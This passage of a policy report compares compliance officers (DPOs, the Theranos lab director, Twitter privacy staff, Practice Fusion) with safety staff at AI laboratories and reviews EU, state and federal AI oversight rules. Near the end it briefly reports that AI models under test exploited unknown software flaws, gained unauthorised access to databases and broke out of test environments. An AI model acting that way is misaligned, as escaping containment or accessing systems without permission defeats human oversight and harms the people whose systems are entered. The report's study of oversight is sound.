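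X then replaced FTI with another firm, BDO. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, describes X as doing this instead of carrying out FTI's recommendations. Companies also change auditors for ordinary reasons, such as price. But an auditor who knows a critical report may lose the client has much the same problem as an officer without protection against dismissal, and the Act's rule on removing the head of compliance doesn't protect auditors.

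The Commission can do more than an auditor. By the time of the second audits, it had sent 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations, according to KPMG. Three had ended, two with binding commitments from the platform and one with a fine. A binding commitment may well change a product, but crediting the compliance officer would require evidence that the officer had asked for the change before the Commission did. Neither these totals nor the audit grades link a product change to an officer.

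### Whether independence costs the officer access

Legal independence could both help and harm a DPO. A DPO who is hard to dismiss is freer to write that the loyalty app is illegal. This protection presumably also made it easier for the German DPOs to arrange meetings between reluctant managers and the regulator. But the product manager may respond to such a meeting by waiting as long as possible to tell the DPO about the next app.

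The inquiry fits this worry, because far more DPOs missed discussions than lost their jobs, but it doesn't show that independence was the cause. A part-time DPO with several clients will miss meetings even when they are welcome. Managers also avoid colleagues without special protection if they tend to bring bad news. Lack of time seems to explain at least as much of the problem as fear of an officer whom nobody can direct, and it would be easier to fix.

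Knowing when DPOs first hear about projects would help to separate the two explanations. An organisation must seek its DPO's advice when it carries out an impact assessment, so there should be a file for each risky project. Regulators could take a random sample of these files and record when each project began, when the DPO first heard of it, what the DPO advised and what the organisation released. If independence makes managers wary, better-protected DPOs should hear about projects later than other DPOs who have the same amount of time for the job. If protection mainly makes DPOs bolder, the better-protected ones should hear at about the same stage as the others, but object in writing more often and get more designs changed.

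Under the German law that applied in the Leistritz case, a company generally had to appoint a DPO if at least ten people regularly worked on the automated processing of personal data, and the strict dismissal rule covered only these mandatory DPOs. Researchers could therefore compare companies just above the threshold with companies just below it that appointed a DPO anyway. About 14% of the replies to the European inquiry reported a voluntary appointment, which is common enough to make the comparison worth trying. But companies that appoint a DPO voluntarily probably care more about privacy, which could give their DPOs more influence and hide some of the effect of weaker protection.

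Multinational groups with separate DPOs in Germany and in a country that gives only the EU minimum protection against dismissal would provide a second check. The DPOs would work for the same parent company, perhaps on the same app. The researchers would have to allow for differences between the national regulators, because a German manager may consult the DPO early out of fear of the regulator.

For platforms, the Commission could ask auditors to pick ten recently launched features at random and find the first message that told the compliance staff about each one. The auditors could then check whether the staff objected, and compare the design on the date of that message with the version the platform released. It would be much harder for management to choose a convenient benchmark for a date than for "sufficient stature".

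## What happens when the officer objects to a product decision

A data protection officer who hears about an app in time to object can still lose the argument. Few of these arguments become public, because they happen in meetings and private emails. Three American companies, Theranos, Twitter and Practice Fusion, are exceptions because they came under investigation, and the resulting testimony and settlement papers show who raised concerns and what each company did about them.

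### The laboratory director at Theranos

Theranos promised to run many blood tests on a few drops of blood. US law requires a clinical laboratory to have a director, and Adam Rosendorff, a pathologist, took the job in mid-2013, shortly before the company launched its tests at Walgreens pharmacies. The founder, Elizabeth Holmes, was later tried for fraud. According to ABC 17 News' *Former lab director who helped reporter break Theranos story*, her lawyer asked Rosendorff to confirm that a director who neglected his legal duties could lose the right to do the job. Rosendorff replied that he had tried earnestly to fulfil those duties but had faced "constraints and pushback from management".

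The laboratory trade publication Dark Daily reports that in the days before the launch, he warned Holmes by email and in person that the company's testing device, the Edison, wasn't ready. He told her, for instance, that its potassium results were unreliable. According to Oxygen, a crime news site, he asked for a delay of a few weeks but came under pressure to keep the original date. Holmes told him Theranos could use conventional laboratory machines for Walgreens instead.

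On paper, this was a real concession, because if Theranos had used only conventional machines, Rosendorff would have changed how it tested patients' blood, even without the delay he wanted. But he still had doubts, and he left in November 2014. He told the jury that he had felt pressured to vouch for tests he had no confidence in, and that he had considered a whistleblower lawsuit, Dark Daily reports. He later helped a newspaper reporter expose the company.

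The law still required Theranos to have a director, so it found less demanding ones, whose role was largely ceremonial. Lynette Sawyer, a co-director, never visited the laboratory. Sunil Dhawan was the personal dermatologist of the company's president, Ramesh Balwani. Dhawan worked between five and ten hours in total as director and visited the laboratory twice, according to Dark Daily. He had no background in laboratory science, but Fortune (2015) noted that he was technically qualified as a medical doctor with supervisory experience. Bloomberg News' *Holmes hired dermatologist when going got rough* reports his testimony that he became a full-time employee one day before a planned federal inspection in September 2015, and "assumed" that he stopped being one afterwards.

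Dhawan was present when the inspectors arrived, but they looked beyond the director's credentials and concluded that the laboratory's practices put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Dark Daily reports that the regulator's sanctions included revoking the laboratory's licence and banning Holmes, Balwani and Dhawan for two years. Another pathologist, Kingshuk Das, joined as director in 2016. Theranos didn't tell him when it hired him that the laboratory had failed an inspection. Das voided an estimated 50,000 to 60,000 test results because the Edison devices were unreliable.

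Rosendorff couldn't get the launch delayed by a few weeks, while Das, in the same post, cancelled tens of thousands of results because of the same device. The inspection seems to be the main difference, which supports the view that an officer's objections take effect because of outside regulators. But by 2016 the press had also exposed Theranos, and the company had much less left to protect. Das also acted long after patients had received the results. If Rosendorff had been able to stop the launch in 2013, many of those patients might never have received them.

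Rosendorff later expressed regret about his testimony, and Holmes used his statements to seek a new trial, according to Dark Daily. But he had put some of his warnings in emails, so his account of them doesn't depend only on his memory.

### Twitter under a federal order

In May 2022 Twitter settled charges that it had collected phone numbers and email addresses for security and then used them to target advertisements. It paid $150 million and accepted a stricter order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. The order required Twitter to assess the risks of every new or modified product and put safeguards in place before launch, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opposition to X Corp.'s Motion for Protective Order* (2023). Twitter also had to control access to user data and let an outside firm assess its privacy and security programme.

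The order let only a small group of designated officers make decisions about user information, as the company, now called X Corp., complains in its *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026). Few compliance officers have that much formal power over a product.

Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022 and cut about half of its staff on 4 November. Within a week the chief privacy officer, the chief information security officer and the chief compliance officer had all resigned. They were the last members of the committee responsible for keeping Twitter's data practices in line with the order. According to two of them, about half of the security programme's safeguards and 37% of the privacy programme's then had nobody in charge of them.

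Musk took over supervision of the programme. Seth Wilson, who ran Twitter's threat management, asked whom to tell about security incidents. Musk told him to "just go straight to me" and said that the liability was his own. This was better than leaving nobody responsible, and it gave responsibility to the person with the power, as the English rules on clinical safety do. But an employee worried about one of Musk's own decisions now had to raise it with him.

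Elon Musk was in a hurry to launch Twitter Blue, which let people pay for a verified account. Damien Kieran, the former privacy chief, testified that the company didn't carry out its usual security and privacy review because the product team was working so fast. Security staff recommended ways to stop people from buying verification to impersonate somebody else, but managers didn't act on some of them, and the staff's concerns didn't delay the launch. Twitter suspended the service the day after launch, following reports of the kind of fake accounts the staff had tried to prevent.

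A month later, staff had more success when Musk told them to give an outside journalist access to Twitter with "no limits at all". The journalist at first received a company laptop and an internal account, and was due to get wider access than an average employee. Longtime security employees feared this would expose private user data and breach the order, so they had colleagues look things up for the journalist instead. Wilson called this a "safer alternative", according to Bloomberg News' *Musk Almost Violated FTC Privacy Order Before Twitter Staff Stopped Him* (2024).

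In February 2024 Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, wrote to members of Congress that the staff were right to be concerned. Her letter, quoted in the Sun Journal, said Musk had directed them to do things that would have violated the order.

The officers who headed the privacy and compliance departments had already left when these employees prevailed. The employees may have succeeded partly because Musk needed security staff to set up the access, whereas the product team could launch Twitter Blue without a proper review. They also offered him an alternative that still let the journalists write their stories. Pushing back can't have been easy, since Wilson had seen a text message from Musk ordering that an executive assistant be given access and that anyone who stood in the way be fired.

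EY, the accounting firm that Twitter had hired as its outside assessor, planned to start work on site in January 2023, but Twitter kept saying that it lacked the resources. EY's main contact changed six times in two months. An EY partner began to wonder whether anyone at Twitter could vouch for the programme, and EY resigned in February.

Most of this account comes from sworn testimony that government lawyers selected to support their side of a dispute. X describes events differently. In its May 2026 petition, it asks the FTC to end the order, which it says has cost close to $17 million in paperwork, and accuses the agency of using the order to question it about journalists. The EY partner also testified to feeling that the FTC was trying to influence the assessment before it began, although the government denies that this was why EY resigned.

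According to X, FTI Consulting replaced EY and found no material noncompliance in the two years to May 2025. FTI had harshly criticized X's European risk assessments, so its approval carries some weight, though X chose which passages to quote. X also claims there was never a "near violation", which is hard to reconcile with Khan's letter. In June 2026 the FTC (2026) asked the public to comment on the petition.

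### The opioid alert at Practice Fusion

Practice Fusion gave doctors free software for patient records. It earned part of its income from drug companies, which paid it to create alerts that appeared during appointments. In 2016 an opioid maker agreed to pay $959,700 for a pain alert and related research. Practice Fusion later admitted the events described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020). Both companies expected the alert to increase prescriptions of extended-release opioids, which are highly addictive. Practice Fusion had estimated that the drug maker would gain 2,777 patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in revenue.

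As early as April 2014, an employee warned a salesperson by email that there were legal implications if a drug company's money influenced clinical decisions, but the sales team carried on. After a new pitch in September 2015, the same employee told another colleague that several things in it were incorrect, and added "Please do not share. Just be aware". The managers in charge of a deal don't have to respond to a warning shared privately between colleagues.

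The chief medical officer was in a better position to object. The law didn't require the role, and no legal power to block an alert appears in the admitted facts. But when the drug maker's marketing staff wanted extended-release opioids on the list of treatments, the sales staff asked the medical officer to approve it, and the medical officer did, despite having no experience treating pain. Practice Fusion had also named the medical officer among the staff who would model the alert's commercial impact.

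Federal guidelines published in March 2016 advised doctors to prefer treatments other than opioids for chronic pain, and to start with immediate-release drugs if they did prescribe an opioid. The medical officer reviewed these guidelines while the companies were designing the alert, but the alert didn't follow them. It listed extended-release opioids alongside physical therapy and ordinary painkillers, even for patients who had never taken an opioid. A nurse in a hazard workshop might have caught this, but so might the medical officer, who had reviewed the guidelines. A company therefore can't assume that a clinician on its staff will object.

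The alert went live in July 2016. At a meeting that December, a lawyer for the drug maker complained that it hadn't gone through proper legal review and considered pausing it. Practice Fusion's presentation at the meeting showed that extended-release opioids had been the least effective of the treatments compared, with only 39% of patients taking them reporting less pain. The alert stayed on. Practice Fusion sent documents for the overdue legal review but left out the alert's commercial purpose, so the reviewers couldn't object to it.

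The alert appeared more than 230 million times, and doctors who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. Practice Fusion removed it, along with every other alert that drug companies had paid for, in spring 2019, around the time prosecutors told the company they were ready to charge it. Until then, the company had repeatedly assured the government that it had found nothing troubling, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020).

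Practice Fusion settled for $145 million in January 2020. The U.S. Department of Justice announced that the company had agreed to separate its clinical work more clearly from its commercial work, and to hire an independent organisation that had to approve any sponsored alert before use. The local US Attorney's office would select the organisation, according to Veradigm (2020), the parent company, so Practice Fusion couldn't choose a lenient reviewer.

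Practice Fusion also had to publish a current list of its software's bugs for customers, including those that affected patient safety, and check twice a year how the software was performing in use. Breaking the terms could cost the company $15,000 a day, under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Additional Compliance Terms* (2020).

The outside reviewer later resigned. Prosecutors alleged that Practice Fusion had not given it adequate access to information and witnesses, had not paid some of its expenses and had not hired a replacement. The company denied breaking the agreement. In March 2022 it settled the dispute by paying $200,000 and accepting eleven more weeks under the agreement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations* (2022). The payment equaled about 13 days of the daily penalty. If the allegations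 were true, even a reviewer with a veto had trouble getting the information it needed from the company.

### What a resignation costs the firm

Resigning is often the strongest protest open to an officer, but it may suit the managers. Rosendorff's departure let Theranos appoint directors who asked for much less. Twitter and Practice Fusion could less easily replace an outside reviewer with a more agreeable one, because a government office had to approve or choose the replacement. Practice Fusion's alleged failure to replace its reviewer also became part of the case against it.

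Regulators could give an ordinary officer's resignation some of the same force. They could require firms to report an officer's departure within a few days, and then ask the officer why he or she left. If federal inspectors had spoken to Rosendorff in November 2014, they might have visited Theranos before September 2015. An officer who wants a good reference may not be candid, but Rosendorff was evidently willing to talk.

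Stronger protection from dismissal, such as German data protection officers have, would help an officer who wants to stay, but it would not have got Rosendorff the delay he wanted.

### When the authorities charge the officer

The authorities may also hold an officer who stays personally responsible for what the firm did. Compliance officers worry about this a great deal. Martin (2015), in *Compliance Officers*, found little evidence that federal regulators intended to punish them merely for running a compliance programme, but also no clear rule that protected them.

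Few people would object to charging officers for their own dishonesty, since their job is to make sure that the truth comes out. Examples include the SEC's action against the compliance officers who backdated documents and the conviction of Uber's former security chief for covering up a 2016 hack.

Authorities also pursue officers who neglect their duties. In the MoneyGram case, the US Treasury sought a penalty from the money-transfer company's former chief compliance officer over failures in its anti-money-laundering programme. Neglect is harder to judge than forgery, because an officer who failed to perform a duty may have lacked the staff to do it. In a 2011 survey that Martin cites, 29% of chief compliance officers said their budgets were insufficient.

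The hardest cases concern misconduct by somebody else. Under the Securities Exchange Act, the SEC can sanction a person at a brokerage for failing reasonably to supervise a colleague who broke securities law. The law protects supervisors who carried out their own duties and had no reasonable cause to think that others were ignoring the firm's procedures, provided those procedures should have caught the violation. A compliance officer who only gives advice isn't a supervisor. But the SEC counts the power to hire, reward or punish people, and the power to stop illegal behaviour, among the signs that someone is one. One SEC commissioner called the boundary between advising and supervising "disturbingly murky".

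Giving officers the power to stop a product may also make them liable when a bad one gets through, so a cautious officer might prefer to remain an adviser. Martin wants the SEC to resolve this by treating only people with real control over others as supervisors, and would leave firms to dismiss officers who merely do their jobs badly.

The argument for personal liability is that it gives the officer leverage, because "I could be fined for this" is harder for a manager to dismiss than "I don't think this is wise". The case of the journalist's access at Twitter offers some support. Bloomberg News points out that breaches of the order could have led to large fines or even charges against individuals. But the staff's testimony was mostly about the safety of the data and compliance with the order, so we can't tell whether fear of personal penalties influenced them.

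Theranos is a less encouraging example. Rosendorff could have lost the right to run a laboratory, but this didn't get him the delay he wanted. The penalty would have fallen on him, while Holmes was the one who could delay the launch. Theranos could also replace him with somebody who had less to lose. A two-year ban from running laboratories would severely damage a pathologist's career, but would probably matter little to a dermatologist who had spent less than two working days on the job.

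Opponents of liability fear that the officer will become a scapegoat, and the Holmes trial shows how this can happen. Her lawyer questioned Rosendorff about his legal responsibilities and asked him to confirm that Holmes wasn't qualified for various laboratory posts, to distance her from what went on there. In effect, because the law required a qualified director, the chief executive's defence had somebody to blame. The jury still convicted her of fraud, and the regulator had already banned her and Balwani along with Dhawan. A rule that punishes the boss as well as the officer makes scapegoating less attractive.

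There is less evidence that liability drives good people away. Martin describes officers' growing anxiety, but anxious people often stay in their jobs. Three senior officers left Twitter in two days, but half the company had just lost their jobs, so the timing doesn't show why they left. EY's resignation is better evidence of a related effect, that careful people may avoid the firms that most need them. EY left because it would have had to sign an assessment that it didn't have time to complete.

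It seems fair to punish officers for lying, hiding evidence or ignoring their duties, but not for being overruled. The law could protect an officer who put an objection in writing and took it to the board. This would give officers a reason to record their objections, and managers would find it harder to claim that nobody had warned them. The risk is that officers would object to everything to protect themselves, and chief executives would soon stop reading the objections.

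### The objections nobody hears about

We can't infer from Theranos, Twitter and Practice Fusion how often companies accept an officer's objection, because the public hears about objections mainly when a manager rejected one and something then went badly wrong. If a clinical safety officer persuades a supplier to fix a dose calculator, no patient is harmed, and prosecutors and reporters don't get involved.

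Suppose officers in each of two industries object to 100 products. Companies accept 90 of the objections in the first industry and 10 in the second. In both industries, one in five rejections leads to harm that becomes public.

| Invented industry | Objections | Officer wins | Officer loses | Cases that become public | Public cases in which the officer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers usually win | 100 | 90 | 10 | 2 | 100% |
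| Officers usually lose | 100 | 10 | 90 | 18 | 100% |

In both industries, someone who read only the public cases would conclude that officers always lose. The second industry has more scandals, but to learn anything from that, the reader would also need to know the total number of objections and how often a rejected objection led to a scandal.

The public record contains a few successes, usually because something had already gone wrong. Martin describes how Ralph Lauren, while introducing compliance measures at a subsidiary, discovered that the subsidiary had bribed Argentine officials. Ralph Lauren quickly reported the bribes, and the SEC chose not to charge it. If its compliance staff had talked the subsidiary out of paying the first bribe, there would have been nothing to announce. We know about the journalist's access at Twitter only because the FTC was already investigating the company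 and took sworn testimony from its former staff.

Famous cases also come from unusual firms. Holmes was committing fraud. A supplier that wants a safe product may well listen to an officer she would have ignored.

Some failures are as invisible as the successes. Nobody would have heard of Dhawan's five to ten hours if Theranos had stayed out of trouble, and the medical officer's approval came to light only through a criminal investigation. Some officers at firms that never have a scandal presumably also sign whatever they receive. So the famous cases probably exaggerate how often managers reject an objection, but they are little help in estimating how often officers fail to object when they should.

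A researcher could avoid much of this problem by starting with products instead of scandals. Twitter's order would make this convenient, because the company must assess the risks of each new product before launch, and an outside assessor already interviews staff and tests samples of its work. The assessor could pick fifty launches at random and record how often privacy staff asked for a change, how often they got it, and who overruled them when they didn't. The launches should date from before the company knew about the study, since staff who expect their objections to be reviewed may start writing some just to have them on record.

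## Safety staffing requirements for AI laboratories

The companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models already employ people to look for dangers in those models. These employees can be overruled on whether to release a model, just as a privacy chief or a laboratory director can be overruled. Legislators have mostly let the companies decide who does this work and what powers they have, but several proposals from late 2026 would bring in outsiders to check the models.

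### What the current rules require

The most detailed rules on staffing are voluntary. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose models are powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", and companies can follow a code of practice to comply with these duties. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on these risks, sets out four jobs for signatories to assign: overseeing how the company handles the risks, managing them from day to day, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring the board that the work is adequate.

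Companies may divide these jobs to suit their structure, but the code also describes an arrangement that is presumed to be sufficient. In this arrangement, a board committee handles oversight, and the executives who run research and products manage the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, handles monitoring and must not also run research or products. The head of internal audit, or someone similar, tells the board whether the whole process works.

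The monitoring executive is the closest these rules come to requiring a specific role. The executive would be one of the top managers, a rank the law doesn't guarantee to clinical safety officers (CSOs) in England, and couldn't also hold the job most likely to create a conflict of interest. But the commitment mentions "chief risk officer" only as an example, sets no qualifications, and gives the executive no power to hold back a model.

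Signatories must also give these people suitable staff, money, information and computing power. Including computing power is sensible, because a safety team needs chips to test a model, and the company could be using those chips to train or sell one.

Three American states regulate the same companies, which they call frontier developers. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law follow on 1 January 2027, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Each requires large developers to publish a framework, which is a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a developer as large if its group's annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people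 or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

The framework must cover "internal governance practices" for carrying out the plan, a phrase that appears in the Illinois Act and in the law firm Mayer Brown's (2025) summary of California's law. A developer could meet this requirement with a powerful safety chief or with a committee that meets twice a year. Neither state requires the developer to appoint a specific officer. DLA Piper finds the Illinois, California and New York laws very similar apart from Illinois's audits, and mentions no required officer in New York either.

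Illinois comes closest to requiring safety staff. From 2028 an outside auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the framework. In practice, the developer will probably need to put someone in charge of this work. A large developer must also give the state the names of three contacts, the first of whom receives the government's questions. The Act doesn't require any of the three to know about AI safety.

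| Rule | Status | Required safety officer | Protection for staff who report dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | None, but one executive should monitor risk and not run research or products | Avoiding retaliation is one sign of a healthy risk culture |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None | Yes, for safety staff |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | None mentioned by DLA Piper | None comparable to California's |
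| Illinois | From January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | None, but auditors assess the powers of senior staff | Yes, for safety staff |

California and Illinois do more to protect safety staff than to make developers employ them. Both protect "covered employees", whom Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* defines as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company. In Illinois, whoever makes a report gets a monthly update, and the company's directors see the reports every quarter, except those that accuse them.

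An engineer on another team who notices the danger first isn't a covered employee, though more general whistleblower laws may help. Legislators removed protection for contractors from SB 53 before it passed, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In Illinois, the whistleblower rules start in 2027 but the framework duty doesn't start until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). For a year, then, an employee can't report a violation of the framework as a violation of the Act. The Act also lists no penalty for retaliation and creates no new right to sue, so a dismissed employee would probably have to rely on the state's separate Whistleblower Act.

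### Posts the laboratories created themselves

Anthropic created a Responsible Scaling Officer under its own policy on dangerous capabilities. In the October 2024 version, this officer was responsible for approving decisions to train or deploy models on the basis of safety assessments, and for telling the board about serious breaches of the policy. On paper, this gave the officer more power over a product than any law described earlier does. But the company could rewrite the policy. The officer it named that month, Jared Kaplan, was also a co-founder and the chief science officer. Colleagues will find it hard to ignore someone of that rank, but the EU code's model arrangement would presumably bar a chief science officer from serving as monitor, because the monitor must not run research.

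AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposes a different post in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Internal auditors would answer to the board instead of senior managers, check whether the company's risk management works, and take reports from whistleblowers. Schuett concedes that senior managers could capture the auditors, and that auditors help only if they can recognise bad practice. The proposal addresses a real weakness, because a safety team that assesses itself has the same incentive to report success as any other department. It would be stronger if regulators could read the audits, as FDA inspectors now can at device makers, though auditors might then put less in writing.

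A dispute at OpenAI shows how insecure safety jobs can look to outsiders. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

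The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to the manner of communication with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, even though talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A laboratory must be able to dismiss someone who mishandles its secrets, but it could make the same accusation against a researcher who had been too frank with an evaluator. The employer's motive was similarly unclear in the Brussels case, where it dismissed a data protection officer (DPO) and cited professional shortcomings.

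State whistleblower law might not have protected employees who disclosed a danger to a private evaluator such as METR either, because California and Illinois protect only disclosures to public authorities and to certain people inside the company. The Illinois auditors will have the same problem in 2028, since the Act gives them access to the materials they need but doesn't list them among the people to whom an employee may safely report a danger.

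### Proposals of late 2026

The nearest deadline comes from the White House. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord in September 2026 and accepted dates for its commitments in December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

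The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The order of the dates is also odd, because the companies will hire their auditors a month before they must have any standards to audit. A company with an existing safety team could meet the first pledge by renaming that team. The board committee may be the most useful part because it could give safety staff a way around the chief executive, but only if the committee hears from them directly.

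*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that are more ambitious. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who checks the models | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An auditor whom the company hires | No approval needed |
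| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Government can block a dangerous model; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government must approve an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Models must meet government standards; government can block them |

According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three bills relies on an officer employed by the laboratory. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a staffing rule, since it would place government employees inside the company to test models before the company uses or releases them. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this power could amount to a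 ban on fully automated AI research.

An embedded evaluator would avoid the basic weakness of required roles, because the manager who wants to release the model wouldn't control the evaluator's pay or career. The best evidence for the idea comes from corporate monitors in American settlements, who reduced violations only while on site. Permanent evaluators might sustain that reduction. But monitors arrive after a settlement, when the company is taking particular care to comply. Evaluators who spend years among the same engineers may also adopt their views or hope to be hired by them.

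Another problem is that most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, although the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. The sponsors were still asking for comments on the text when they released an outline of it in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The other two bills rely on private verifiers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports this approach, praised an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, arguing that fixed rules can't keep up with AI. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he called for a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for results. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June draft that preceded the bill would have required developers to hire a licensed verifier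 within a year and repeat the process every six months. It would also have let the government order extra audits after an incident.

Competition may not have the effect Freedman hopes for. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so a verifier that loses one client loses about a fifth of the market. X replaced the firm that harshly audited its European risk assessments, and other auditors have probably noticed. Licensing would help if the government revoked the licences of lenient verifiers, but the government would need experts to recognise leniency, and those experts could do the testing themselves. The institute suggests that with so few laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent.

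Developers are also helping to write the rules. Anthropic supported SB 53, and in October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. American defence contractors shaped the sentencing guidelines on compliance programmes in much the same way. That history is a reason to read a company's draft closely, though companies also know things about their work that legislators don't.

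The Massachusetts Senate has passed a smaller proposal that could become law first. It would require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk, but the House version has no similar provision. The two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

### Where the comparison with medicine and finance breaks down

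A pharmacist who becomes a clinical safety officer brings a licence, years of training and a settled idea of what harming a patient means. AI safety has no licensed profession, so a researcher who signs a false assessment has no registration to lose. A pharmacist who leaves after refusing to sign one can return to a pharmacy, but a researcher's other employers may be a handful of rival laboratories, which might hesitate to hire somebody known for blocking releases.

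Shared professional norms may matter as much as the licence, and Rosen and colleagues thought competition law lacked such norms. People who work on AI safety often care about it intensely, but they disagree about which dangers are serious and how much testing is enough.

The officer also has no agreed standard to apply. Everyone in the hazard workshop could see that a dose a thousand times too high was wrong, but under the state laws each developer defines its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes its own safeguards. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends this approach because the companies hold much of the expertise and the evidence is changing fast. The approach is reasonable for a first law, but it means that an officer who calls a model too dangerous is offering an opinion, and a manager can find a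 qualified colleague who disagrees.

Vague rules can also strengthen an officer, as they did for German privacy officers once their bosses feared scandals and regulators. But if a laboratory's leaders fear competitors more than the government, vague rules are more likely to help the people who want to release a model.

Independent experts are scarce. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU code wrote that the market for people who know this work and would take a government job is extremely tight. They wanted the AI safety unit at the EU's AI Office to grow to 100 staff. In one small example of the problem, a member of the Carnegie report's writing group has since joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another of its writers has joined the California office that receives reports under SB 53. Each move may be good for the new employer, but independent oversight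 is hard to staff when the laboratories want to hire the same people.

The biggest difference between health software and AI models may be when they can cause harm. A dose calculator can't hurt a patient until a hospital switches it on, so a clinician who signs off the release can act in time. But an AI model can do damage while the company is still testing it. Ziosi and colleagues write that models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases, and Representative Jacobs spoke of models that "break out of test environments" and hack other companies. An officer who could only refuse a release would have been unable to prevent an accident during testing.

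The EU code and Illinois partly allow for this. Signatories of the code run lighter tests at chosen points during development, and Illinois developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The SAFE AI Act would go further by having evaluators test a model before the company uses it internally.

Much of the loss from an AI catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares in the laboratory. The encouraging results for bank risk officers may therefore be weak evidence about AI safety officers, whose position is more like that of a compliance officer trying to stop a bribe.

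AI laboratories are easier to supervise in one respect, because there are so few of them. The EU code's drafters expected it to cover only 5 to 15 companies, whereas NHS organisations reported thousands of software deployments. A regulator could know every laboratory's head of safety by name. But the small number also makes it hard to study whether requiring a safety officer works. Phasing in the requirement by lottery across five companies would not produce a reliable statistical result, so legislators will have to borrow evidence from other fields or learn from individual cases.

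### Stop authority and recorded overrides

Hardly any legally required officers have the authority to stop a launch, so there is little direct evidence that this authority works. The indirect evidence is fairly good. Medical device makers run extra tests when the FDA can refuse to approve their products, and the laboratory director at Theranos, who had no authority to stop a launch, couldn't get one delayed by a few weeks.

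In an AI laboratory, the officer's power should also apply before release, for instance when the company wants to let staff use a new model widely or to connect it to the internet during a test. The chief executive or the board could overrule the officer, but only in writing.

There are serious arguments against giving an officer the power to block a model's release. A company that dislikes the power can appoint somebody who will never use it. Careful people might turn the job down if the power made them liable as supervisors, as it can under the SEC's rules. Without an agreed standard, an officer may also block a useful model for poor reasons while a less careful rival releases its own. The officer also needs the facts, and Practice Fusion's outside reviewer allegedly didn't get them despite having a veto.

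A duty to record overrides is less burdensome and would be useful even without stop authority. European organisations often reject a data protection officer's advice without recording why. At Theranos and Practice Fusion, written objections later helped to establish what managers knew. The EU code already expects signatories to track key risk decisions for the AI Office, but they may wait to compile this material until the Office asks for it, which makes it a poor record of what executives were thinking at the time.

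Critics usually argue that officers would protect themselves by objecting to everything and that managers would hold the real discussion off the record, and both would happen to some extent. Limiting the record-keeping duty to cases where the officer formally recommends stopping or delaying something would keep the file short enough for a director to read. None of the evidence shows that such records change many products, but they take little work to keep, and a regulator could use them to see how often managers follow the officer's recommendation.

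### Access to the regulator and protection from dismissal

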